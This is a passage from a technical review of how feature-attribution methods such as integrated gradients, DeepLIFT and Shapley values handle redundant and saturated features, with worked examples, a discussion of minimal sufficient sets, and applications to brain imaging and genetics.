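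To measure how far the methods fall short, they also removed random sets of features of various sizes from a thousand inputs in each dataset, and correlated the change in output with the summed attributions of the removed features. As the sets grew, the correlation fell steadily for the method that scores features by removing them one at a time. In one image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that this method ranked highest changed the output more at first, but after about 20 removals, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

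However, randomly drawn sets are a weak test of redundancy. If each set contains a tenth of the features, it includes both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time. A method could score well on this test and still give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing a whole redundant group.

Saturation may also be less common in practice than the example suggests. Shrikumar and colleagues used attributions to choose which pixels to erase from MNIST images, up to a fifth of them, to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation was uncommon on that dataset. The test covered only one small image network, so it is weak evidence about networks trained on thousands of correlated genes.

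Many classifiers saturate at the end, where a sigmoid function converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues consider an output of sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.5 at the baseline. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost exactly 1 and x₁ gets a credit of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each gets 0.25, which halves the credit for x₁ even though its value has doubled.

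They recommend explaining the score before the sigmoid. The credits are then 50 and 0 for the first input, and 100 and 100 for the second. The two features in the second input are not redundant on this scale, because removing either one halves the score. Whether two features count as redundant can therefore depend on which output a researcher explains.

### When the larger feature takes all the credit

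Now consider the larger of two features, which a network can compute as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (1, 0.9) the output is 1. If x₁ were missing, x₂ would still produce 0.9, so x₂ is a good substitute.

The input to the ReLU is 0.1, which is positive, so the ReLU has a slope of 1. The gradient for x₁ is therefore 1. For x₂ it is 1 through the direct connection and −1 through the ReLU, which adds up to 0. Gradient times input gives (1, 0).

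Integrated gradients gives the same result. At every point on the path after the start, x₁ is α and x₂ is 0.9α, so x₁ is larger and the gradient is (1, 0).

The ReLU's input and output both rise by 0.1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives it a multiplier of 1. The feature x₁ gets 1 × 1 = 1. The feature x₂ gets 0.9 through the direct connection and −0.9 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.

RevealCancel treats the two pushes on the ReLU separately. The positive push is 1, from x₁, and the negative push is −0.9, from x₂. The positive part of the ReLU's change is

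½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(0.1) − ReLU(−0.9)] = ½(1) + ½(0.1) = 0.55

and the negative part is

½[ReLU(−0.9) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(0.1) − ReLU(1)] = ½(0) + ½(−0.9) = −0.45

So x₁ gets 0.55, and x₂ gets 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

These are also the Shapley values. x₁ contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added after x₂, for an average of 0.55. x₂ contributes 0.9 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after x₁, for an average of 0.45. Shapley values differ from integrated gradients because they include the case where x₂ is present and x₁ is absent, which is not on the straight path.

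In this example, the attribution rule itself causes the concentration. Training did not cause it by favoring one correlated feature over another, because swapping the values of x₁ and x₂ never changes the function's output.

A small change in the input can also move all the credit. At (0.9, 1), integrated gradients gives (0, 1). If x₁ and x₂ are equally noisy measurements of the same thing, each will be larger in about half the cases, so a ranking averaged over many patients will place them close together even though each single explanation credits only one. But if both features are always positive and x₂ is always 5% lower than x₁, x₁ gets all the credit for every patient and x₂ ends up at the bottom of the ranking.

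At an exact tie such as (1, 1), the input to the ReLU is 0 along the whole path, and a ReLU has no well-defined slope at 0. Software commonly uses a slope of 0 there, which gives x₂ all the credit. If the network had computed the same function as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₁ would have received all the credit.

Image networks often use maximum operations in "max-pooling" layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Shrikumar and colleagues say it is an open question how best to pass credit through these operations.

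RevealCancel isn't always the better rule, because it can credit inputs that had no effect. Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(x − 1), and one feature raises x by 2 while another lowers it by 1.5. The total of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the unit stays at 0. Rescale gives both features zero credit, whereas RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5. If inputs below the threshold are only noise, Rescale's answer is more sensible. In the simulated DNA task described earlier, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy results with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one than with RevealCancel everywhere. On MNIST, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse.

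### Substitutes and partners

An even split has a drawback of its own: it can look the same whether the features are substitutes or need each other. The maximum needs only one large input, while the minimum needs both. At the input (1, 0.9), the rules give these credits for x₁ and x₂:

| Rule | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1, 0 | 0, 0.9 |
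| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel), Shapley values | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The Shapley values are nearly the same for both functions, so a reader can't tell from them alone whether removing x₁ would barely change the output or bring it to zero. Removing one feature at a time does distinguish the two functions, although the resulting credits don't add up to the output.

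For the minimum, the effects of removing each feature alone add up to 1.8, twice the effect of removing both. For the maximum, they add up to 0.1, a tenth of the joint effect. When the single effects add up to much less than the joint effect, the features at least partly compensate for each other's removal.

### Ten features that share one credit

The saturated function extends easily to a larger group. Add an unrelated feature with a modest effect of its own:

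f = min(1, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) + 0.2x₁₁

When every feature is 1, the output is 1.2. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give x₁₁ a credit of 0.2 and each of the group's ten members a credit of 0.1. Integrated gradients gives each member 0.1 because the group's sum reaches the limit a tenth of the way along the path. DeepLIFT does so because the ReLU's input changes by 10 while the output changes by 1. Shapley values give the full credit of 1 to the first member added, and each member is first in a tenth of the orders.

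So x₁₁ ranks first, even though removing it lowers the output by only 0.2 and removing the whole group of ten lowers it by 1. Gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal do worse because they give each member of the group a credit of 0.

In a group of k such features, each gets 1/k. With 20 members, each gets 0.05, so ten unrelated features with credits of 0.06 would fill a top-ten list. Removing all ten would change the output by 0.6, while removing the group of 20 would change it by 1. If a laboratory adds more markers of a biological process and the network uses all of them, every marker can therefore rank lower even though the process has the same influence as before.

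A network that behaves quite differently can receive the same credits. If the output were the average of the ten features, each would again get 0.1, but setting five of them to 0 would halve the output instead of leaving it unchanged, as it does with the saturated function. An engineer therefore can't work out from an attribution of 0.1 how much a broken sensor would affect the model's output.

Dilution also occurred in Shrikumar and colleagues' DNA simulation. Each sequence could contain up to three copies of a pattern, and the label depended only on whether the pattern was present. In sequences with several copies, DeepLIFT split the credit for the pattern's presence among them, so each scored lower than a single copy would have.

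Adding the members' credits together recovers the group's total of 1, but this requires already knowing which features belong to the group. Methods that credit whole groups therefore have to identify each group's members first.

### Measuring the credit of a redundant pair

These examples can be calculated by hand. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation in a trained forecasting model. Its synthetic data had eight features. Two were equally noisy copies of the signal that determined the target, and the other six were noise.

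Their method computes a Shapley value for each feature at each time step, replacing absent values with the feature's training mean. It explains the squared error of the model's forecast instead of the forecast itself, so a feature gets credit for reducing that error. They defined the pair's joint value as the increase in error when both copies are missing, and calculated the share of this value that each method credited to the pair. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten runs. The last column is a theoretical value for one-at-a-time removal, derived below.

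| Correlation between the copies | Shapley values | Removing one at a time | Theoretical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 | 51% |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 | 83% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the missing half by saying that the remaining copy compensates for the one removed. This is only partly right, because if the remaining copy compensated completely, as in the saturated function, removing the copies one at a time would give the pair no credit.

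A simple linear model accounts for most of the figures. Suppose a forecaster gives both copies the same weight w, the copies have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the forecaster's errors are unrelated to either copy, as they are for the best linear fit. Replacing one copy with its mean adds w² to the average squared error. Replacing both adds the variance of w(x₁ + x₂), which is 2(1 + ρ)w². The two single removals together therefore account for a share of

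2w² / [2(1 + ρ)w²] = 1/(1 + ρ)

At a correlation near 1, removing one copy halves the forecast's response to the signal. Because the error is squared, this increases the error by only a quarter as much as removing both, so the two copies' separate scores add up to half the damage of removing both. One-at-a-time removal would give the pair full credit if it explained the same linear forecaster's predictions instead of its errors. The shortfall therefore comes from the squared error as well as the redundancy.

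Shapley values also don't always give a pair its joint value. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole features instead of single time steps as the units of credit, the pair got 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 percentage points. Shapley values guarantee the right total only for all features together, not for any smaller group. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that removing a feature's entire history creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training.

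They then compared rankings on three real datasets, with three types of forecaster and three training runs for each combination. They deleted inputs in order of importance and measured how fast the forecasts got worse. When they replaced deleted inputs with training means, the Shapley ranking beat the one-at-a-time ranking in 26 of 27 runs. When they instead used values predicted from the remaining inputs, it did so in only 11. Predicted values partly restore the information that a deletion was meant to remove, so the two tests measure different things. The advantage of Shapley values under redundancy therefore depends on how a feature's absence is defined.

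### What should happen when two inputs become copies?

A second study tried to score how well attribution methods handle redundancy. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a family of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. For redundancy, they make one feature gradually turn into a copy of another:

x₂ = αx₁ + √(1 − α²) × noise

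As α approaches 1, x₂ becomes identical to x₁. The test then merges the two features into one and measures how far the explanation moves, a distance called drift. The score is 1/(1 + drift), so a perfect score is 1.

Sengupta and colleagues applied this to DeepSHAP with 100 background cases. The redundancy drift was 0.91 on recordings of brain activity (a score of about 0.52), 0.76 on smartphone motion data (about 0.57) and 0.98 on Norwegian electricity demand (about 0.51). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had drifts between 0.97 and 1.00. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that redundancy is a dominant cause of unreliable explanations.

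The figures are weak support for that conclusion. When Sengupta and colleagues just added a little noise to the inputs, DeepSHAP's drifts were 0.95, 0.76 and 0.98, almost the same as for redundancy. Redundancy therefore doesn't seem to have added much to the drift.

A more basic problem is that the test deletes the copy's credit before comparing the two explanations, instead of adding it to the credit of the feature that remains. For the linear model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ at (1, 1), every rule gives (0.5, 0.5), so deleting the copy's credit leaves 0.5. The test's merged input removes x₂ and raises x₁ to x₁ + αx₁, which is 2 for an exact copy, so the merged feature gets a credit of ½ × 2 = 1. The drift of 0.5 is exactly the credit that the test deleted. Adding the two credits together would have given a drift of 0.

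For any α, the drift in this example is 0.5α, so it grows as the two features become more alike, but Sengupta and colleagues' own axiom requires it to shrink to zero. In their appendix, they define the redundancy score a second way, without merging the features, which makes the reported numbers harder to interpret.

Sengupta and colleagues' own method, MCIR, does best on the test, with a drift of exactly 0 by construction, but it illustrates the same problem. MCIR scores a feature by how much information it adds beyond the features most correlated with it. If x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, neither adds information beyond the other, so both get a score of 0. The pair would disappear from the ranking, however much the prediction depends on it. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on the test isn't sufficient, since an explanation that never changes would get a perfect one.

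They also offer a proof that DeepSHAP can credit two copies unequally. For the function x₁x₂, when both features have the value v, the difference between their Shapley values is

φ₁ − φ₂ = v × (background mean of x₂ − background mean of x₁)

With v = 2 and background means of 1 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, the attribution to x₁ is 1 higher than the attribution to x₂. If the features are copies in the background data too, their means are equal and the difference is zero. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to choose the background carefully, but it doesn't show that DeepSHAP generally favours one copy over another.

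Another of their experiments suggests that redundant features split the credit roughly evenly. When they duplicated one sensor channel in motion data, DeepSHAP gave the original 0.33 and the copy 0.31, and integrated gradients gave them 0.42 and 0.40. An even split lowers each copy's rank, but a reader who knows the two belong together can add their scores to recover the pair's total credit.

### Backup components in language models

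Parts of a language model can also substitute for one another. Here the features are internal components such as attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. Researchers often judge a component's importance by removing it and measuring the change in output. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer changed its behaviour and made up for part of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout could not explain the compensation. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the work to single attention heads in several families of models. It found that the compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Up to 30% of a head's direct effect could return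 because the model rescales its internal signals before producing an output. As with the maximum of two features, removing one component at a time can therefore give little credit to a component that contributed heavily to the original output.

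## Whether the top-ranked features form a minimal sufficient set

SHAP and DeepLIFT divide credit among all the features that affect the model's output. They do not search for a minimal sufficient set, meaning just enough features to produce the prediction. People sometimes explain short attribution lists as such sets, but a gene's absence from the top ten doesn't show that the listed genes already supply its information.

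### Sufficient, minimal and necessary

As before, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define two properties of a set, given a tolerance ε:

S is sufficient if |f(x) − v(S)| ≤ ε

S is necessary if |v(all features outside S) − v(no features)| ≤ ε

A set of features is sufficient if keeping only those features preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing them erases it. A sufficient set is minimal if no proper subset of it is also sufficient, although a different sufficient set may have fewer features.

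Suppose a model outputs 1 if any of ten markers is high and 0 otherwise, and a patient has all ten high. Each marker is a minimal sufficient set on its own. The only necessary set is all ten, because the output stays at 1 if any marker is left high. Finding every member of a redundant group like this therefore requires looking for a necessary set, since a minimal sufficient set includes only one of them.

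### The answer depends on how absent features are filled in

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both equal 1 in the input being explained, and the baseline is 0. If absent features are set to their baseline values, {x₁} is sufficient and {x₂} is not. If absent features instead take values that are likely given the present features, {x₂} is also sufficient, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1.

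For the model ½x₁ + ½x₂, an output of 1 requires both features under baseline filling but only one of them, x₁ or x₂, under conditional filling. Two analysts could therefore correctly report different minimal sets for the same prediction.

Logic-based explanations use a stricter standard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) calls a set of features a sufficient reason if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same for every possible value of the other features. In the saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂), x₁ = 1 keeps the output at 1 when x₂ falls to 0, but it is not a sufficient reason if x₂ can be negative.

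### Credits can add up when the features do not suffice

Features with 90% of the credit may not produce about 90% of the change in output on their own. Completeness guarantees only that all the attributions add up to that change. In the smaller-of-two network, integrated gradients and Rescale gave x₁ all the credit, yet x₁ alone produces an output of 0.

Shapley values have the same problem. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For a review that contains both "nice" and "very good", the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The top two words, "good" and "nice", give a score of only 0.7 on their own. The minimal sufficient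 set for the score of 0.9 is "very" and "good", which includes the lowest-ranked of the three words.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) tried the adding-up rule on 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They ranked positions by integrated gradients and took them from the top until the credits added up to the amount needed for a positive prediction. The selected positions often failed to produce one. The ranking used the size of each credit regardless of sign, which may have put some unhelpful positions near the top. They did not test DeepLIFT or SHAP.

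### A top-k list can hold several copies of one signal

Even a sufficient list may not be minimal. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be copies of one signal in the function

f = 3 × min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.8x₄ + 0.7x₅

With every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 4.5. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give each of the three copies a credit of 1, x₄ a credit of 0.8 and x₅ a credit of 0.7. The three copies rank highest, but together they produce an output of 3, the same as one copy alone. Adding features in ranked order reaches 4.5 only when all five are included, although one copy plus x₄ and x₅ would be enough.

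*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) identifies this crowding-out as a weakness of integrated gradients. Its method chooses the top feature, fixes it at its real value in the baseline, and recomputes the attributions. In the example, fixing x₁ at 1 saturates the first term, so x₂ and x₃ get no credit in the next round and the method moves on to x₄ and x₅. Leaving out the other copies brings the list closer to a minimal sufficient set. The paper states that it aims to name only a few of any redundant features, and that crediting all of them is a different problem.

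Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CIDR*, tested whether the words an attribution method ranks highest form a minimal set for removal, rather than a minimal sufficient set, in text classifiers. The words passed if removing them all lowered the predicted probability to 0.5 or less and putting any one of them back raised it above 0.5. On one sentiment dataset with the language model BERT, the top words usually failed. They passed for about 16% of sentences with DeepLIFT, 24% with GradientSHAP and 30% with integrated gradients. The test is harsh on rankings because the researchers set the length of each list by a formula, and a list of the wrong length fails.

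### When the claim is nearly right

The top-ranked features are most likely to form a minimal sufficient set when features contribute separately. Carter and colleagues show that if a model's output is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the features with the largest positive contributions form the smallest set that reaches a given threshold. The size of that set depends on the weights. If a linear model uses only five of 10,000 genes, and all five push the prediction in the same direction, the top five reproduce its output and none can be dropped. If it spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 genes, a top-ten list accounts for 1% of the change from the baseline.

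The top-ranked features of a nonlinear network can also come close to a minimal sufficient set if training has made the network rely on very few features. The network in the simplicity-bias experiment is an extreme case. It ignored 249 perfectly predictive features and used a single feature that was enough on its own, so the attribution method only identifies the feature that training had already selected.

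Even in an additive model, a minimal sufficient set can leave out features the model used if their contributions cancel. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a beer review that praises the appearance and smell but criticises the taste. The model adds up the three scores, and smell and taste cancel exactly, so the minimal sufficient set contains only the words about appearance.

### Searching for sufficient sets directly

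Carter and colleagues' alternative to ranking is to search for what they call sufficient input subsets. They set a threshold τ for the decision, replace absent features with their averages, and look for small sets that keep the output at or above τ. The search, called backward selection, works as follows:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, and permanently remove the one whose absence lowers the output least.
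2. Repeat until every feature is gone, keeping a record of the order.
3. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches τ.

The restored features form the first set. The algorithm then masks them and searches the remaining features for another set, stopping when the output from those left can no longer reach τ. It removes every feature before restoring any because the output can fall below τ and then recover as more features are removed. For one handwritten digit, stopping at the first drop below τ would have produced a needlessly large set.

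The procedure guarantees that no single feature can be dropped from a set, but not that the set is the smallest possible. It is also slow, taking about 50 million runs of the model to find the first set among 10,000 genes. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) introduces a faster version that uses gradients to remove features in batches. This version still guarantees that its sets are sufficient, but they may be larger.

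In tests on beer reviews, Carter and colleagues compared these sets with equally long lists of top-ranked words from integrated gradients and two other methods. The lists often fell far short of the threshold. When the researchers added words until the lists were sufficient, the lists were significantly longer than the sets from backward selection.

The search is harder for logic-based methods, which must verify that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction. According to Bassan and colleagues, finding such explanations for neural networks is at least NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Even for additive models made of small neural networks with continuous inputs, finding a smallest sufficient reason remains hard.

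### One prediction can have many minimal sets

Suppose a prediction needs one active gene from each of three groups of ten. Any choice of one gene per group is a minimal sufficient set, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 of them. A report of one set names three genes and leaves out 27 that could have taken their places.

Carter and colleagues' algorithm can return several sets, but no feature may appear in more than one. In the three-group example, it could find ten sets that together contain all 30 genes. In the five-feature function above, with τ = 4.5, it finds one set, containing one copy plus x₄ and x₅, then stops because the other two copies can't reach 4.5 without x₄ and x₅. Camburu and colleagues point out the same limitation with the review "Tastes good, refreshing". Either adjective is enough when combined with "Tastes", but only one of the two sets can include "Tastes".

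*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji) pairs sufficient reasons with necessary reasons, which correspond to what other researchers call contrastive explanations, or sets of features that can change the decision if their values change. Each contrastive set must contain at least one member of every sufficient reason, since any sufficient reason left intact would preserve the decision. In the ten-marker example, each marker is a sufficient reason by itself, and the only contrastive set is all ten. A search for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction therefore finds the whole group, while a single sufficient reason includes only one marker.

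### Between sufficiency and necessity

Bharti and colleagues combine the two goals by looking for a set, up to a maximum size, that minimises

α × (sufficiency error) + (1 − α) × (necessity error)

The errors are the two differences in the definitions above. The combined error measures only sufficiency when α is 1 and only necessity when α is 0. With α = ½, a combined error of 0.05 means that neither error exceeds 0.1.

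One study computed sufficient and necessary sets of features for a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In its example scans, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage. One area of bleeding could be enough for the network's prediction, so a doctor who saw only the sufficient set might overlook the others.

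Bharti and colleagues also tested existing methods, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, on 20 of these scans. They rescaled the attributions to between 0 and 1 and kept the pixels above a cutoff. At cutoffs below 0.1, many of the methods found sufficient sets. At higher cutoffs, only the sets found by optimising for sufficiency stayed both small and sufficient. None of the existing methods found necessary sets. This gives the original claim some support, but a cutoff below 0.1 keeps even weakly credited pixels, so the result provides little evidence about a top-ten list.

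A second experiment used a network that detects smiles, with a generative model to fill in the missing parts of each face. The mouth alone was sufficient for the network to detect a smile. But when the researchers removed the mouth and kept everything else, the generator drew another smile, because the rest of the face implied one. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes.

When removed features are filled in with likely values predicted from the remaining ones, a necessary set can include features that the model ignores. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁, removing x₁ alone has no effect because x₂ predicts its value, so the necessary set must contain both. That would suit a scientist who wants the whole correlated group. However, weakly correlated genes also carry a little information about x₁, so a strict tolerance could make the set very large. Estimating the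 likely values of thousands of genes from a few hundred patients is also difficult.

### A minimum instead of an average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its smallest contribution across all the orders in which features can be added, whereas Shapley values use the average. A feature that adds nothing in at least one order scores 0 and is treated as redundant. MinShap measures a contribution by how much the feature improves the best possible predictions across the data, so it identifies redundancy in the data rather than how a particular trained network works.

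Their example is a chain in which x₂ is x₁ plus noise, x₃ is x₂ plus noise, and the target is x₃ plus noise. Once x₃ is known, the other two add nothing. The two scores nevertheless look quite different:

| Feature | Average over orders (Shapley) | Minimum over orders (MinShap) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.33 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.83 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1.83 | 1 |

x₁ and x₂ get positive Shapley values because they are informative when they come before x₃. The ordinary average thus gives credit to redundant features by design, which is the opposite of selecting a minimal set. A feature's high Shapley value doesn't mean that the others couldn't replace it.

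Under the minimum, two exact copies both score 0, as they do under Sengupta and colleagues' MCIR, so their signal disappears from the selection. The method also assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set will add nothing to a larger one. This assumption fails when the target depends on whether two binary inputs differ, because either input can be useless alone but essential when combined with the other.

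In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, MinShap selected the right features more accurately than three established methods, but it missed more of them when data were scarce. On Californian house prices, it selected three of eight features for a random forest, which then had a mean squared error of 0.346. With the seven features selected by a competing method, the error was 0.316, so the shorter list was not quite sufficient.

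### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often judge attribution methods by tests that seem to measure sufficiency or necessity. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) analyses two of the most common. A deletion test replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest-ranked, and a good ranking makes the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, and a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the output curve.

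The two tests can favour opposite rankings. For the five-feature function, the outputs after each step are:

| Test | Copies first: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅ | One copy first: x₁, x₄, x₅, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 3, 3, 3, 3.8, 4.5 | 3, 3.8, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0.7, 0 | 4.5, 3.7, 3, 3, 0 |

The ranking with one copy near the top and the others last does better on the insertion test, because its top three features already restore the full output. Ranking all three copies highly gives a better deletion result, but only if the test runs long enough. After two deletions, the ranking with one copy first still looks better, at 3.7 against 4.5 (lower is better). A short deletion test can therefore penalise a method for ranking a whole correlated group highly.

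Hama and colleagues proved that ordering features by Shapley value gives the best possible score if the model is an increasing function of separate contributions, but not always if features interact. On house-price and particle-physics data, Kernel SHAP did best overall, and integrated gradients came close with much less computation. These scores are relative, so a method can score best even if its top ten features are not sufficient.

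### Removing features and retraining

Deleting features also creates inputs unlike the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. To avoid this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average value, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how much accuracy falls.

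Image data is highly redundant. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of pixels from ImageNet photographs, new networks trained on the altered images still reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. In a similar test on smaller images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no drop in accuracy for DeepSHAP or integrated gradients until 70% of pixels were removed.

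These results don't show that the rankings were unfaithful. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and a network uses only x₁, a faithful method ranks x₁ first, but a new network trained without x₁ can use x₂ and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a full set of redundant features is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the results partly reflect the structure of the data, and that ranking attribution methods by ROAR alone can mislead.

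Because ROAR retrains the network after removing features, it is uninformative about short lists when genes are correlated. If ten groups of ten genes predict a disease, removing one gene from each group still leaves nine substitutes in each, while removing ten irrelevant genes leaves all the groups intact. A retrained network could do almost equally well in both cases, so the test would barely distinguish between a list that represents every group and one that misses them all.

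## What attribution finds and misses in brain imaging and genetics

Brain scans and genomes contain large groups of correlated features. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of voxels, and neighbouring voxels tend to become active together. People usually inherit nearby genetic variants together, and geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. A network can often predict well from a few members of such a group, but the researchers who trained it usually want to find every member, because they are studying the brain or the disease rather than the network.

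Both fields also have older methods that test one feature at a time. Neuroscientists fit a general linear model (GLM) to each voxel to see whether its activity differs between mental states. Geneticists run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests each variant for a link to a trait. If two features are exact copies, both get the same result, so these tests don't concentrate credit on one copy or dilute it across both. But a variant with no effect on a disease can pass the test because people usually inherit it with one that does.

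Researchers can judge an attribution map by how faithfully it reflects the network or by how well it agrees with outside evidence. A method can do well on one standard and badly on the other.

### Faithful maps that leave out known brain regions

*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compared nine attribution methods on three fMRI datasets. In the first dataset, 58 people felt heat on their forearm or looked at photos of an ex-partner or a friend. The other two each included 44 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. One group moved their fingers, toes or tongue, and the other looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places and tools during a memory task.

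For each dataset, the researchers trained ten 3D convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in a volume, to identify the mental state from a scan. The networks differed only in their random seed and in how the training data were split. On scans from people left out of training, they averaged 89.3% accuracy at telling heat from rejection, 96.2% for the five movements and 77.8% for the four kinds of picture.

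Thomas and colleagues measured agreement with outside evidence by comparing each attribution map with a GLM of the same scans and with a meta-analysis by NeuroQuery. NeuroQuery uses 13,459 publications to predict which brain locations are associated with a term such as "face perception". They measured faithfulness with a deletion test, setting the highest-ranked voxels to 0 and recording how many they had to delete before accuracy fell to chance.

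The study also tested whether the maps changed when the network had random weights or was trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same can't carry much information about what the network learned. The table shows which methods did comparatively well.

| Method | Agreed with brain maps | Faithful | Changed with random weights or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Yes | No | Yes |
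| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLIFT SHAP (DeepSHAP) | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LRP | No | Yes | No |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU, and Guided GradCAM combines the resulting map with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the input.

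In the maps for faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. The GLM also found activity in the upper part of the superior temporal gyrus and in parts of the supramarginal gyrus and precuneus. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation included these regions too, but DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP left them out. DeepLIFT SHAP gave some credit to the precuneus but highlighted only a small part of the fusiform face area.

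Thomas and colleagues explain this by redundancy in the data. A mental state is often associated with activity in a large cluster of voxels, and a network may be able to identify the state from only some of them. A perfectly faithful map would show only the voxels the network used. They argue that gradient methods highlight a broader set because they measure how sensitive the output is to each voxel, rather than how much each voxel contributed.

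They therefore recommend DeepLIFT SHAP, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients to researchers who want to understand the network's decisions. They recommend guided backpropagation or plain gradients, along with a comparison against standard analyses, to those who want to know which brain regions are associated with a mental state.

### Why redundancy may not be the whole explanation

If a network's output doesn't depend on a voxel at all, the gradient for that voxel is zero. Plain gradients highlighted the superior temporal gyrus, so the networks' outputs must have depended on at least some voxels there. Redundancy could explain why those voxels still contributed little.

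The maps also differ in how they treat signs. Thomas and colleagues took absolute values for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, but not for DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Because the maps are averages over trials and people, positive and negative contributions may have cancelled and removed some regions from the DeepLIFT maps.

Plain gradients may also have scored lower on the faithfulness test partly because ranking voxels by absolute gradient leaves out sign and scale. In a linear model, gradient times input gives exactly the change in output from setting a voxel to 0. Ranking by absolute gradient also puts some voxels that count against the correct state near the top, and deleting those raises the network's confidence in that state.

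The finding that the two standards conflicted on these datasets still holds. The maps combined all ten networks, and attributions varied little between them, so a single training run doesn't explain the omissions. The evidence that redundancy caused the omissions is weaker. Testing this directly would require removing the omitted regions, or training a network on them alone to see whether they carry the same information.

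### Later results from other brain data

Later in 2023, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal reached a different conclusion about plain gradients in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*. They simulated electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, so they knew where and when each signal occurred. They tested twelve methods on convolutional networks that took input from 62 electrodes.

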